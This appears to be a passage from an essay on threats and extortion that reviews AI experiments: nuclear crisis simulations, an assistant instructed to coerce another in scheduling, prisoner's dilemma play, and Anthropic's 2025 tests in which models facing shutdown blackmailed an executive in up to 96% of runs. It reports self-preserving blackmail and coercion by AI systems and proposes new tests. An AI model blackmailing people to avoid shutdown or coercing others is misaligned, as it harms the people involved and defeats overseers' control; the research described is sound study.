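A reputation for bluffing was also dangerous. In two games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. GPT-5.2 had not chosen all-out nuclear war in either game. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and this turned a final warning in one game and a limited nuclear campaign in the other into attacks on cities. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on the same risk of unintended escalation.

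Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side when an escalation was unintended, but none did. Opponents usually took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An agent committed to punishing automatically would face this problem whenever its mechanism misfired.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested, as he expected.

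### A negotiation over a meeting

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two AI assistants arrange a meeting for two team leads. In some runs, they told one assistant to use coercion and let it file a damaging review of the other team lead or report the other assistant for misconduct. The coercing assistant got its preferred time in 53.5% of these runs, but 44.7% ended with no meeting, while none did when neither assistant used pressure. The 44.7% is an upper bound because these runs stopped after 8 messages instead of 12. The researchers also told the coercing assistant not to concede, which made some deadlock inevitable.

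Refusing a threat doesn't by itself produce a fair deal. Every pair of calendars contained a time that suited both people, and the assistants nearly always found it when neither applied pressure. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, it accepted the coercing assistant's preferred time in only 13% of runs, but 83% ended with no meeting. It mostly avoided the bad deal, but the other side wasn't free to offer a good one. Bob's refusal can likewise stop Alice from profiting, but if they also have something useful to agree on, she has to be willing to drop the threat and discuss it.

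### Models that blackmail

Some language models have made threats without being told to. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional company settings. According to its summary, which appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail when this was necessary to pursue their goals. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

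In one scenario, a model faced shutdown and had information that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta described its plan as risky and unethical but went ahead with it.

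This kind of threat is much closer to extortion than to self-defence, although it partly resembles deterrence because it is meant to stop the executive from acting. The company is entitled to turn off its own software, and the executive would have had nothing to fear if the model had never read about the affair. Exposing him would serve no purpose except to influence his decision.

Anthropic designed the scenarios to make a model choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, and the company supplied the compromising secret. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. A lower rate in a newer model would be hard to interpret, because the developer might have trained it not to blackmail anyone, or the model might have recognised a well-known test.

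For Bob, the more important gap is that these rates measure only how often a model makes a threat. They don't show whether it would have left the executive alone if it had expected him to refuse, or how often it would have carried out the threat if he refused.

### Repeated games and ambiguous proposals

Researchers know more about how models behave when they can repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Payne describes a 2025 study in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play this game repeatedly, making nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even among hostile players, and did very badly against them. Claude adapted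 more to its opponents.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, report that recent models consistently cheat when they play a social dilemma only once. They also compare several mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile. This matters for threats because an agent that cooperates only when cheating is unprofitable probably won't avoid extortion on principle. But players in these games can't demand something in return for not doing harm, so the games can't measure how large a demand a model would make or accept.

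An agent has to recognise extortion to refuse it. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which studies how models reason about the two. If models differ on borderline cases as much as philosophers do, two agents with the same policy of refusing extortion could still respond differently to the same proposal.

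### Testing an announced refusal

The case for committing in advance depends on whether people make fewer threats against a target they know will refuse. None of these experiments tests this. GPT-5.2 announced a refusal in Payne's simulation, but nobody compared similar games with and without the announcement, and Claude could take territory whether GPT-5.2 agreed or not. The scheduling experiment couldn't test it because the researchers told one assistant to coerce the other. Smith and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had specifically studied coercion between AI agents before, so the effect of announcing a refusal to such agents is probably still untested.

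A suitable experiment would have to leave the threatener free not to threaten. Suppose a language model plays Alice for thousands of rounds, with a new target each time. In each round, it can earn $100 from a safe job or demand $1,000 from the target. If the target refuses, the model can spend $500 to destroy the target's $10,000 or walk away. Researchers would randomly assign each target one of four policies:

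| Target's policy | What the threatener knows |
|---|---|
| Always pays | It can check the rule that makes the target pay |
| Never pays | It can check the rule that blocks payment |
| Never pays | It has only the target's word |
| Never pays | Nothing |

If the model threatened the targets in the second row less often than those in the last, that would show that knowledge of the commitment deterred it. The third row would show whether a promise works without proof. The instructions would need to describe the payoffs neutrally, without suggesting that backing down is shameful or that threats are expected.

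The results would also show whether known refusers lose less than known payers. Suppose a payment is a tenth of the loss from ruin, and the model threatens 40% of the known payers and both threatens and ruins 3% of the known refusers. Refusers then lose less on average, because the break-even rate of ruin is 4%. But with 1,000 known refusers, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 4%, so refusing might be no better than paying. With 5,000, the range would narrow to between about 2.5% and 3.5%. Running that many rounds would be slow with human volunteers but fairly easy with language models.

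Researchers could then change one condition at a time. They could let later targets see what happened to earlier ones, to find out whether the model ruins a target known to refuse, as a warning to the others. They could also delay news of the refusal until the model had committed to carrying out the threat. Researchers should also test different models in both roles, since the scheduling results depended heavily on which model was the target.

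In a simpler test, researchers would add one sentence to a blackmail scenario in half the runs, telling the model that the company never reverses a decision because of a threat. About 360 runs in each half would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the blackmail rate from 40% to 30%. If the rate didn't fall, the model might not have believed the company, or it might not have been choosing threats for what they would achieve. Asking the model beforehand how likely the executive was to give in would help separate these explanations.
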